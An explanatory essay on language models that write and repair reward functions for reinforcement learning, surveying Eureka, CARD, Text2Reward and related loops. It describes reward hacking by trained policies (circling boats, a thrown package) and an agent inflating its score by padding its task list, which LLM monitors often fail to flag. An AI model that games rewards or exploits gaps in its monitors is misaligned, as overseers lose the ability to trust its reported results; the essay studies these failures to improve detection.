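# Language models that repair reward functions, and the exploits they leave behind

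## Reward functions, reward hacking and the repair loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use it to teach simulated robots to walk, and AI companies use it to make language models better at mathematics and programming. Training responds only to the score, so the scoring program determines what the system learns, including behaviour that nobody meant to teach it.

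Since about 2023, language models have written some reward functions. In some pipelines, a language model writes the reward function, receives information about the trained system's behavior, and rewrites the function when something looks wrong. Whether the final function is sound depends a good deal on which faults the model can detect.

The system under training is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in the current situation. The *reward function* R is the code or rule that scores what the policy does. In the simplest setting, it scores every step, and the return of an attempt τ with states s and actions a is the sum of those scores, G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Training tries to raise the average return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it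 optimises, so a policy can achieve the highest possible average return and still behave badly.

The designer usually has some other measure in mind. Someone training a robot to grasp might reward closeness of the gripper, contact and height of the object, but will judge the result by how often the robot picks the object up. That second measure, kept separate from the reward and used to compare trained policies, is the *success metric*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states the designer's problem in a form that builds on work by Satinder Singh and colleagues from 2009:

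R* ∈ arg max over R of E[ F( A_M(R) ) ]

Here A_M(R) is the policy that a learning procedure A produces in an environment M under reward R, and F is the success metric. The designer wants the reward whose trained policy does best on F, but training optimizes only R.

### Shaping and verifiers

Using F itself as the reward often fails in practice. A robot that earns a point only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for progress along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

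Shaping speeds up learning, but it can also change which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Give every state a value Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel, so the total added reward depends only on where the attempt began and ended. Discounting aside, going in a circle therefore adds no reward. The classical guarantee covers a Φ that stays fixed over time, as Bahrpeyma notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

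Most shaping in practice has no such guarantee. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found shaping in at least 13 of them, such as a bonus for staying near the middle of the lane. None of the eight they examined closely described its shaping separately from the true goal. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues study rewards written by language models for small grid puzzles, and they say these rewards also lack the form the guarantee needs.

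A language model's reward often comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks finished work and gives a reward, typically 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Some of the verifiers it describes compare a final answer with an answer key, some run the work, for example by testing a program, and others are language models that read the answer and judge it.

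Verifier mistakes can accumulate during training if the policy can learn to trigger them. A common training method has the policy write several answers to one question, then scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that eight answers to a hard question are all wrong and the verifier accepts one. The accepted answer scores about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer. If the acceptance was random, the next error will reinforce something else. But if it came from a feature that the policy can reproduce, such as a format or a keyword, repeated errors will reinforce that feature. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can make learning stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

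### Reward hacking

An *exploit* is a way to earn high reward without doing what the designer intended, and using one is *reward hacking*. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly defines reward hacking as an agent finding flaws in the reward function or the task specification and taking shortcuts that raise its reward without completing the task. Reward hacking is also commonly called specification gaming. Knox and colleagues dislike both terms because the terms seem to blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. The complaint is fair, and the definition does not require intent from the policy.

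Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

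In DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues treat this as shaping gone wrong. The targets served as rewards on the way to the finish, but they changed the best policy from racing to circling. Under Ng and colleagues' formula, the shaping rewards would have cancelled out over each lap of the lagoon, because the lap ended where it began. The game's points did not cancel, so the agent earned full points on every lap.

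Anyone watching the boat would soon have seen that something was wrong, but other exploits are subtler. Knox and colleagues mention a racing agent that was rewarded for staying in the centre of the track. It drove competently but never took the best line through a bend. They remark that such loopholes, which limit performance without dominating it, are harder to find by observing the learned policy.

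### Writing rewards by hand

Before language models were involved, reward design was mostly a cycle of manual edits, and for many teams it still is. An engineer writes a reward function, trains a policy, watches what it does, then changes the reward and trains again until satisfied. Eight groups of authors in the self-driving review told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight described some version of this cycle. The reviewers found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in that literature. Their explanation is that designers would probably have found any such loophole by trial and error and tuned the reward to avoid it. That would also leave less obvious loopholes in place, though the reviewers did not test the idea.

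Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the cycle directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people, mostly doctoral students, design a reward function in a one-hour session. All 30 had research experience or in-depth coursework in the field.

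The task took place on a grid of at most six by six squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at every step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and their reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Those whose agents came in the top ten would get a small bonus.

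Even so, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues tested each reward by computing the best policy under it for every placement of food and water, then comparing that policy's performance with that of the best policy under the true metric. 25 of the 30 rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The placement changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so a participant who happened to get easy layouts could have seen an agent behave well and found nothing to repair.

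The main cause was participants' habit of ranking how good each state was and turning the ranking into numbers. In their spoken reasoning, 83% did this, whereas only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time. One participant reasoned that it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and set a reward of 0.3 a step for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both. Each line of this ranking looks sensible, but the agent can exploit the reward, and its best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever. The agent receives 0.3 at each step while it drinks, whereas a trip to the food risks thirst, at −1 a step until it gets back to the water.

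Further editing did not reliably help. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. About half of all participants named a specific error before at least one of their edits. Nearly everyone (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people tuning a reward for a simulated moon landing also preferred denser rewards to sparse ones.

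I would not read the 53% as an error rate for professional engineers, who have more than an hour and usually more than one environment to test in.

The way the rewards failed is more likely to carry over to other tasks, because it came from how people reasoned about reward rather than from anything specific to the grid. Booth and colleagues also had an exact success metric to check against, which many designers lack.

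### The repair loop

Nothing in this cycle requires a person to do the writing. In *Eureka* (2023) a language model writes reward code and edits it using feedback from training, and many systems have followed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* represents 14 published methods as variants of one loop. In general form, with R for the reward function or verifier, P for the policy and E for the evidence, a *repair loop* looks like this:

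```
1  R ← write(task)
2  repeat
3      P ← train(R)
4      E ← examine(P, R)
5      if good_enough(E) or out_of_budget: return R
6      R ← revise(task, R, E)
```

The *reward writer*, a language model, carries out lines 1 and 6. At line 1 it has only a description of the task and some information about the environment, often the source code. Line 3 trains one or more policies or, when R is a verifier, may just test an existing model against it. Line 4 turns the resulting behaviour into something the writer can read, such as success rates, training statistics or a written critique. A change at line 6 that stops R from rewarding an exploit is a *patch*. Any exploits still rewarded by the R that line 5 returns are the *remaining exploits*.

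The writer learns about the policy's behaviour only through E, and the decision to stop usually depends on E as well. For the grid puzzles, Wang and colleagues' loop trains a policy for 500 attempts, stops revising if the success rate has reached a threshold, and otherwise returns the results to the writer with a diagnosis, for at most three rounds. A full training run of 3,000 attempts follows. The final policy therefore trains for much longer than any policy the writer has had evidence about, and if the rounds run out, the last revision goes into full training without a trial run. Knox and colleagues suspected that human designers also train for longer under the final reward than under the versions they tested. In both cases, testing could miss an exploit that takes a long time to learn.

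The six lines describe a *reactive* loop, which patches only the flaws that training has revealed. If no policy finds an exploit at line 3, E contains nothing about it and the flaw stays in the reward. Zhong, Segal and colleagues, in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), describe the usual response to benchmark exploits as reactive too: someone discovers an exploit, removes the offending submission, patches that one verifier and moves on. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

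The alternative is to search for exploits deliberately. In line 3, instead of a policy that is learning the task, the loop runs a model instructed to earn the reward without doing the task, as Zhong and colleagues do. The loop can then patch an exploit before any training run has found it. It now ends when the attacking model fails to find an exploit or the budget runs out.

Both kinds of loop rely on a model's judgement of what counts as a fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* warns that using such judgements to guide further optimisation risks passing on errors that the same evaluators may not detect. The central claim about repair loops makes this warning more specific. A repair loop removes only the exploits that its reward writer can recognise, meaning that the writer can notice them in the evidence, judge them to be wrong and trace them to some part of the reward. The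 exploits that still earn reward when the loop stops are therefore the ones the writer cannot recognise.

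## What the language model is shown about the trained behaviour

A reward writer can react only to the evidence it receives, so the same model may repair a fault in one loop and leave it in another. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. They ran two repair loops, both with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the reward writer. In one loop, GPT-5 received only numbers from training, and the humanoid threw the package. The benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the target, and the loop never repaired the fault. In the other loop, GPT-5 also examined videos of the behaviour, and the humanoid eventually pushed the package as instructed.

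The numbers-only loop was a rerun of Eureka. GPT-5 presumably knows the difference between throwing and pushing, but it could not tell from the numbers which had happened.

### Eureka and reward reflection

In October 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA and three universities published *Eureka*, which uses GPT-4 to write reward functions. One round of the loop goes as follows.

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the policy observes. It gets no existing reward function to copy.
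2. It writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Each must return the total reward and the value of every term in it.
3. The simulator trains a policy on each reward function that runs without errors.
4. A success metric, which people wrote for the benchmark, scores every policy, and the program picks the highest scorer.
5. The program turns the training record of that one policy into text. GPT-4 reads the text together with the winning reward function and writes 16 new versions.

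For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the search five times, with five rounds in each search, producing 400 reward functions. At the end, Eureka returns the reward function whose policy scored best on the success metric.

Ma and colleagues call the text in step 5 *reward reflection*. It lists the value of each reward term, the success metric and the episode length at about ten points during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The success metric alone can show that a reward works badly, but not which term is causing the problem. When they cut the reward reflection down to the success metric, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

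The full test covered 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of hands. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the ones reinforcement-learning researchers had written for the benchmarks on 24 of the tasks (83%). The average normalised improvement was 52%. The success metric used to measure these results was also used to select Eureka's rewards, so any exploit that counted as success under that metric would have made Eureka look better.

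### What an exploit looks like in the numbers

If a policy behaved like the boat in CoastRunners, reward reflection would show the term for hitting targets rising while the success rate stayed at zero, and a careful reader could suspect an exploit. But GPT-4's prompt tells it to rewrite the whole reward function if the success rate is always near zero, which may remove the exploit without anyone having identified it.

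The prompt's other tips for GPT-4 are to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value hardly changes, and to rescale any term much larger than the others. These tips all concern whether training can make progress on the reward, not whether the policy is doing the task in the intended way.

If the humanoid threw the package instead of pushing it, the package's distance to the target would fall and the success rate would rise much as they would with a push, so the language model would have no mismatch to notice. Lee and colleagues' main criticism of Eureka is that different kinds of misbehaviour can produce identical numbers, which leaves the language model with nothing to base a repair on.

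A revision that *Eureka* prints in full is a good example of how little the numbers can settle. In this task a robotic hand has to turn an object to one target orientation after another, and the score is the number of consecutive targets it reaches. GPT-4's first reward had a single term, which grows as the object nears the target orientation. During training the term rose from 0.03 to about 0.3 and stayed there, while the score climbed from 0 to about 9. GPT-4 judged the term mostly adequate. It noticed that episode lengths varied and added a penalty for large angular velocities, to encourage stable spinning. With ω for the object's speed of rotation, the code computes:

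```
penalty = exp(−10 · (ω − 5))   if ω > 5
penalty = 0                    otherwise
```

This penalty shrinks as the speed increases. Just above the threshold it is close to 1, about three times the average value of the orientation term. At a speed of 5.5 it is 0.007, and beyond that it is practically zero. A hand that spins the object very fast therefore escapes the penalty, although GPT-4 describes it as applying to all speeds above 5.

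The score rose anyway, from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka tests each intermediate reward with only one training run, so some or all of the gain may be noise. The next round of reward reflection would not have exposed the mistake either, because one would expect an average penalty near zero whether the hand stayed below the threshold or spun far above it.

### Discarding a reward without understanding it

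The mistaken penalty stayed because the policy scored well. Selecting rewards by score can also help the designer. In each round, GPT-4 receives feedback only on the winner of the 16 rewards, and the other 15 are dropped. Some of the policies trained on those 15 may have found exploits. If an exploit lowers the score on the success metric, the program discards the reward without GPT-4 having to recognise the exploit.

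A repair loop with a success metric can remove exploits that its writer does not recognise, if the metric penalises them. The exploits to worry about are those that the writer does not recognise and the metric does not penalise.

Selection is weaker than patching in some respects. It can only choose among existing candidates, so if all 16 rewards share a flaw, the selected one will have it too. And because the language model gets no information from a discarded reward, it may write the same flaw again in the next round.

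How much selection helps depends mostly on what the metric measures. In one *Eureka* task, two robotic hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The metric records a success when the kettle's spout comes within a small distance of the bucket, whether or not any water is poured. Starting from the human-written reward, Eureka raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. Neither that reward nor GPT-4's revision contains a term for water. The policies may well have poured, but a policy that held a level kettle against the bucket would have scored just as well.

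Selecting policies by a metric can also favour the wrong one when it matters how the task is done. For a simulated humanoid that has to run as fast as possible, the metric is forward progress. Ma and colleagues replaced reward reflection with a person's comments on the behaviour. The person said that the robot was squat-jumping, then that it walked like a duck with its torso very low, and then that it hopped on one foot, and GPT-4 revised the reward after each comment. Twenty students from outside the project later compared the resulting gait with the one from Eureka's best automatic reward. Fifteen preferred the gait shaped by the comments, although it was slower (5.58 against 7.53 on the forward-velocity measure) and selection on forward progress would have rejected it.

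The person's comments did not guarantee a sound fix. To replace the squat-jumping with running, GPT-4 added a reward for alternating leg movements, but the code measures only the difference between two joint positions at a single moment. A robot that holds a lopsided pose can therefore earn as much of this reward as one that alternates its legs. When GPT-4 fixed the hopping, it also dropped the penalty for a low torso that it had added one round earlier, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

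The automatic version of Eureka seems more prone to this kind of loss. Its prompt keeps only the latest reward and its reflection, so the reason for an older patch may be gone when GPT-4 writes the next revision.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports larger tests of these points, as described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots. On humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies exceeded 75% of the reference reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of task completion on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, but only 0.26 on the humanoid benchmark. This roughly fits the idea that a metric works well when an object's final position defines the task, and badly when posture and movement are part of it.

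Even so, selecting by task success was one of only four design choices out of 30 that clearly improved results in the same study. Another was keeping a history of four turns in the prompt.

A simulated success metric may also leave out strain on the hardware. If the metric records only speed, a policy can raise its score by over-exerting the motors. Li and colleagues describe tests of DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka, on a real four-legged robot. With a reward that Eureka had found in simulation without a safety instruction, the robot did not walk at all. DrEureka instructs the language model to consider safety when writing the reward, and with its reward the robot walked at 1.21 metres per second, even without DrEureka's randomised training conditions.

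On a real robot, someone usually has to build the success metric first. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents build an automatic check for each task and refine it using people's assessments. They then try to improve the robot's performance on that check. This closely resembles a reward repair loop, except that the agents mostly change the policy or its training code. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), another survey, the agents inspect real rollouts (recorded attempts) as they work.

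ENPIRE treats the human effort as something needed only once, so people assess the check before the agents start optimising policies against it. People will learn of an exploit that emerges during optimisation only if an agent reports it or somebody happens to look.

### A person describes the failure

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) asks for human comments after every training run. GPT-4 first writes a reward function from the instruction and a compact description of the environment. The user then watches a video of the trained policy, looks at the learning curve and writes down what is wrong, without seeing any code. The user therefore has to notice the exploit and judge it to be wrong, while GPT-4 only has to trace the complaint to the reward function.

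Without any feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 robot-arm and mobile-manipulation tasks. Xie and colleagues tested the feedback itself on a much smaller scale, with themselves as the users. For one task, stacking a cube on another, they took three rewards that GPT-4 had written with a worked example in its prompt and three written without one, and gave two rounds of comments. The success rate went from zero to nearly one for the rewards written with the example but improved less for the others, so a good description of the failure did not fully make up for a poor starting reward.

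A person's description of the behaviour can identify errors that no reward term measures. In another case, GPT-4, told to make a four-legged robot lie down, wrote a reward that produced a robot lying the wrong way up. The instruction had not specified an orientation. A user wrote that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward fixed the problem. Reward reflection could have revealed this error only if one of the reward terms already measured which way up the torso was.

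Exploits that look right on video go undetected here. A gripper may squeeze an object much too hard, or a policy may behave well from the starting positions in the video and badly from others. The learning curve can even make an omission look like an improvement. On a door-opening task, Xie and colleagues found that a generated reward outperformed the expert's partly because it made the task easier to learn by leaving out the final stage, in which the robot has to stabilise the door. A user who watched until the door was open and saw a steeper learning curve than the expert reward's might have had no complaint.

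Human feedback is also laborious. One search in Eureka trains up to 80 policies, and few people would want to watch and comment on all of them.

### Comparing successful attempts with failed ones

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, use an ordinary program in place of the person. Their system, CARD, gives GPT-4 a training summary much like Eureka's, along with *trajectory feedback*, a record of individual attempts. The program picks the attempts with the highest and lowest total reward. For each one, it lists the policy's observations and the value of each reward term at regular intervals, and flags whether the attempt succeeded.

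Some exploits are much easier to spot in this record than in an average. If a policy collects reward by moving in circles, the attempt with the highest reward is marked as a failure, and the list shows which term kept adding to the reward.

CARD also checks a revised reward before spending a training run on it. It stores attempts from earlier training and computes what the new reward would have paid for each. Write r̄(τ) for the average reward per step of an attempt τ, τ⁺ for a successful attempt and τ⁻ for a failed one. Ignoring discounting, the new reward passes if

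min r̄(τ⁺) > max r̄(τ⁻)

so that even the worst-paid success earns more per step than the best-paid failure. In practice CARD tolerates some exceptions, with a threshold of 0.8 for the accuracy of the ordering. A reward that fails the check gets no training run. GPT-4 instead receives the share of successes that outscored failures, with details of two of the attempts, and tries again.

With two revisions per task, CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 robot-arm and mobile-manipulation tasks, including three where it beat them. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for a rerun of Eureka. On a door-unlocking task, the first revision followed the training summary and trajectory feedback and had no effect. In the second, which followed the preference check, GPT-4 added a large reward for completing the task and made other changes to the terms, and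 the success rate rose considerably. On two other tasks, a third round of revision made performance clearly worse.

The check depends on the success flag, so it can reject a correct patch for an exploit that sets the flag. A thrown package, for example, counts as a success. If GPT-4 somehow recognised the throwing and penalised it heavily, thrown packages could earn less per step than gentle pushes that fell short of the target. The new reward would then fail the check, and CARD would send the writer negative feedback about it.

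Another limitation of stored attempts is that they come from policies trained on earlier rewards, so they are unlikely to contain an exploit that only the new reward reinforces.

Comparing averages can also miss an exploit. Sun and colleagues compare reward per step because successful attempts often end early, so a longer failure could earn a higher total. But training raises the total reward, which does depend on length. Suppose a successful attempt ends after 50 steps at 1 point a step, while a failed one hovers near the goal for 200 steps at 0.6 points a step. The reward passes the check because the successful attempt has the higher average. Ignoring discounting, though, the failed attempt earns 120 points in total and the successful one 50, so the policy does better by not finishing. GPT-4 could still detect the problem after the next training run, because the summary would show a low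 success rate.

### Showing the model a video

Video lets the language model that writes the reward function see much of what Text2Reward's user sees, without needing the user. *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Narin, 2024) added video to Eureka's loop. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the usual numbers and 200 frames from a one-minute video of the best policy.

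The test covered two simulated robots, a four-legged one and a humanoid, that had to run as fast as possible. To isolate the effect of video, Narin gave the model the same starting reward functions once with video frames and once without, and had it generate 32 new ones each time. On the four-legged robot, the best new reward function scored 6.13 with video and 3.38 without. On the humanoid, the best scored 5.42 with video and 4.81 without.

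Narin suggests that video can help identify reward hacking, but the experiment did not test this. It scored the robots on forward progress, and most of the students had preferred the slower humanoid, which scored lower on that metric. The results are some evidence that video helps a model write rewards for running fast, but they don't show whether the robots ran in a way that anyone would want.

Sampling 200 frames from one minute of video gives one frame every 0.3 seconds, so rapid shaking or a brief contact can fall between frames. Forces do not appear in the images. The numbers given to the model may cover some of what the video misses, but only if a reward term measures it. The model is also shown video of only the best policy, so it does not see the exploits learned under the rewards that were discarded during selection.

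The Reward Design Agent, the system that got the humanoid to push the package, uses video more thoroughly. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package, standing behind it and keeping contact, and writes a reward with a term for each. It then examines several rollouts of every trained policy and gives each subtask a score between 0 and 1, with a written reason. In one summary, it criticises the humanoid for repeatedly throwing the package instead of gently pushing it. Because this criticism is attached to a particular subtask, it gives GPT-5 the information it needs to recognise the exploit. GPT-5 uses the summaries to revise the subtasks and the reward over five rounds.

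Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 watch videos of the final policies and rate how well they followed their instructions. According to figures from Li and colleagues, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 on four humanoid tasks and the Eureka rerun averaged 0.47, though the two had similar success rates. Both loops followed instructions well on 12 tabletop tasks, which left less room for video to help. The comparison does not isolate the effect of video, because the Reward Design Agent also works with subtasks and selects its rewards differently.

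Eureka keeps the reward whose policy does best on a human-written metric, while the Reward Design Agent keeps the one with the highest average of GPT-5's own subtask scores. This is why the agent could reject a throwing policy that the benchmark accepted, but it also removes the protection of a separate metric. If GPT-5 overlooks an exploit in the video, the policy gets a good score and its reward may be selected that round, even if the policy would have scored poorly on a human-written metric.

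Models overlook things in video. On FailBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, the best of 13 detectors built on vision-language models judged the outcomes of robot manipulation with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Exploits are probably harder to detect than ordinary failures, since the final state may look exactly like success.

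## What it takes to recognise an exploit

Each of the three steps in recognising an exploit can fail. Noticing it requires a *trace*, some sign of the exploit in the evidence that reaches the writer. Then come the *judgement* that the behaviour is wrong, and not just clumsy or unfinished, and the *attribution* of the fault to a part of the reward that the writer can change. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of recognising a given exploit is a product:

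P(recognise) = P(trace) × P(judgement, given a trace) × P(attribution, given both)

A more capable model may be better at judgement and attribution, but it cannot make up for a missing trace. GPT-5 probably needed only a video of the thrown package, not extra skill, to object to it.

Judgement can fail even when the trace clearly shows what the agent did. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a clerical task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent's visible score is the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. Other language models monitored the agent, with prompts that named two ways of inflating the score, dropping unfinished orders from the list and marking orders complete without doing the work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, caught all ten scripted examples of these exploits.

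Kezendirane also scripted a trick that no prompt named, which was to pad the list with orders from outside the assignment and complete those. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 padding episodes and none of 25 new ones, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Gemini usually described the padding accurately but classified the episode as an incomplete task.

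Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, correctly identified the exploits, but its explanations described things that had not happened. Given the full record, it flagged all 25 of the new padding episodes and none of 25 similar-looking honest ones. In explaining the first batch, however, it claimed, for example, that the agent had removed orders when the agent had added them. A writer who trusted that explanation would guard against removals and leave the padding exploit in place.

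### A repair loop with a list of faults

Wang and colleagues treat reward design as debugging, and their experiments come closest to testing these three steps in a loop that rewrites rewards. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes the rewards, and the tasks are mostly puzzles from the MiniGrid collection. The reward function receives the action, the original reward and named facts such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. It also has a memory that lasts for one attempt, so it can give the bonus for picking up a key only once per attempt.

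With s for the success rate and m for the mean reward per attempt, the loop runs as follows:

```
f ← write(task)
repeat up to 3 times
    train a new policy on f for 500 attempts
    measure s and m
    if s ≥ 0.95: stop revising
    w ← warnings(s, m)
    f ← revise(task, f, s, m, w)
train a new policy on f for 3,000 attempts
```

An ordinary program computes the warnings from fixed thresholds:

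| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | m > 0.5 and s < 0.2 |
| Shaping too weak | m < 0.1 and s < 0.1 |
| Learning has stalled | s between 0.1 and 0.7, improvement below 0.05, more than 1,000 attempts |

The warning about stalled learning never fires on these puzzles, because the trial runs last only 500 attempts. Every revision prompt also lists the same three faults to avoid: bonuses given at every step, confusion about which number stands for which action, and bonuses too small to guide learning. Wang and colleagues call the first fault *reward flooding*, in which small rewards come so often that they outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

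Haiku therefore gets help with all three steps of recognising an exploit. The success rate and mean reward can contain a trace of it, the hacking warning provides a judgement, and the list nearly provides the attribution because it includes an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

### What walking in circles pays

In the DoorKey puzzle, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. One generated reward for the 8×8 version gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect this bonus and finished the task in only about 5% of attempts.

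According to the Farama Foundation's official *Door Key* documentation page, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for success and 0 for failure. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a limit of 640 steps for the 8×8 version and calculates a reward of 0.9747 for an 18-step solution. That limit is consistent with the 360 steps that *StructRL* (2026) uses for the 6×6 version, since both equal ten steps per grid square.

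Assuming Wang and colleagues kept the standard limit, the forward bonus changes the sums like this:

| Behaviour | Total reward | Discounted by 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every one of 640 steps is forward | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Tightest circle, turning on every second step | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Solving the puzzle in 18 steps | at most 1.33 | at most 1.15 |

The figures for solving are upper limits because they treat all 18 steps as forward moves, whereas a real solution includes turning, picking up the key and opening the door. One-off bonuses for the key and the door would raise the figures a little, but the circling agent could collect those bonuses too.

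Circling earns at least about five times as much total reward as solving the puzzle. But Wang and colleagues train with a discount of 0.99, which makes the tightest circle worth about as much as a solution, though a wider one can be worth more. The order in which the agent discovers the two probably matters as well. It gets a reward for walking from the first step, but gets one for reaching the goal only after it has happened to do three things in the right order. Without shaping, agents reached only 2.3% success on this puzzle after 3,000 attempts, so early in training the agent has often been rewarded for walking and almost never for finishing.

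This exploit is easy for the hacking rule to catch. Even the tightest circle earns 6.4 per attempt, far above the threshold of 0.5, and the 5% success rate is far below the 20% threshold. The flaw is also a single line of code that breaks an explicit instruction in the revision prompt.

### Taking the help away

Wang and colleagues measured how much this help mattered by removing parts of it. In one version, Haiku received the numbers and a request for a better reward, but not the list or the warnings. In another, it received the numbers and the list. The table shows the success rate after full training, in per cent, with the standard deviation across roughly ten seeds, each a complete repeat with different random numbers and its own generated rewards. In the other puzzle, documented in Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the agent has to fetch an object, and the instruction contains no clue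 to where the key is.

| Help given to Haiku | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, never revised | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 |
| Revision with numbers only | 68.6 ± 38.9 | 11.5 ± 10.1 |
| Numbers and list | 87.6 ± 30.6 | 70.7 ± 42.9 |
| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 86.7 ± 28.5 |

On KeyCorridor, revising from the numbers alone left agents at 11.5% success, about the same as with no shaping (11.7%). Adding the list raised success by 59 points (95% interval 32 to 84). The list gives the kinds of fault that rewards like this tend to have but no information about the particular run, so the result suggests that Haiku repairs faults when it has names for them and otherwise often fails to. Gemini seems to have followed a similar pattern on Kezendirane's scripted episodes, where it caught every named trick but excused the unnamed one. But when an agent used the same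 named tricks unscripted, Gemini caught only 6 to 11 of 14 attempts, depending on the prompt and the evidence it received.

One DoorKey run that Wang and colleagues print in full fits this reading. The original prompt had asked for one-time bonuses, but Haiku's first reward gave 0.01 per step for holding the key while the door was still shut. The policy succeeded in 29% of attempts, which was too high for either active warning to fire. Haiku still removed the per-step bonus in its next revision, using only the numbers, its own code and the list. Success in the trial runs rose to 67% and then 78%, and full training on the final reward reached 99%.

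The printed code also shows how hard it is to know which change fixed the reward function. The final function records the furthest column that the agent has reached in each room, and Wang and colleagues count this among the improvements, as a guide to exploration. But the function doesn't reward reaching a new column, and the record is not an input to the policy, so the tracking cannot have affected training. A higher success rate shows that a revision helped, but not that the writer (or anyone else) identified the fault correctly.

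A line in the list such as "do not add per-step bonuses" can work as a plain instruction, which Haiku could obey without connecting the bonus to the agent's behaviour. This may not matter for repair, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about whether Haiku can recognise an exploit.

Many of the repaired faults were probably not exploits, either. Wang and colleagues sorted 49 revised rewards and found that the main fault on MiniGrid was misuse of the interface, such as attaching a bonus to the wrong action number. Flooding was more typical of the simulated robots. No warning covers interface errors, so only the list could have pointed Haiku to them, which may be why the list helped so much on its own. A model can still miss a fault it has a name for. When a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the same 49 rewards into the same categories, it found all 17 interface errors but only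 15 of the 23 cases of flooding.

### How much of this holds up

The value of the warnings is much less certain than it looks from the table. On DoorKey, nearly all of the gap between 87.6% and 97.6% comes from one seed, in which the version without warnings ended at 1% and the full version at 100%. Without warnings, the other nine seeds average about 97%. The warnings may have made the difference on that seed, or Haiku may have been unlucky in the run without them.

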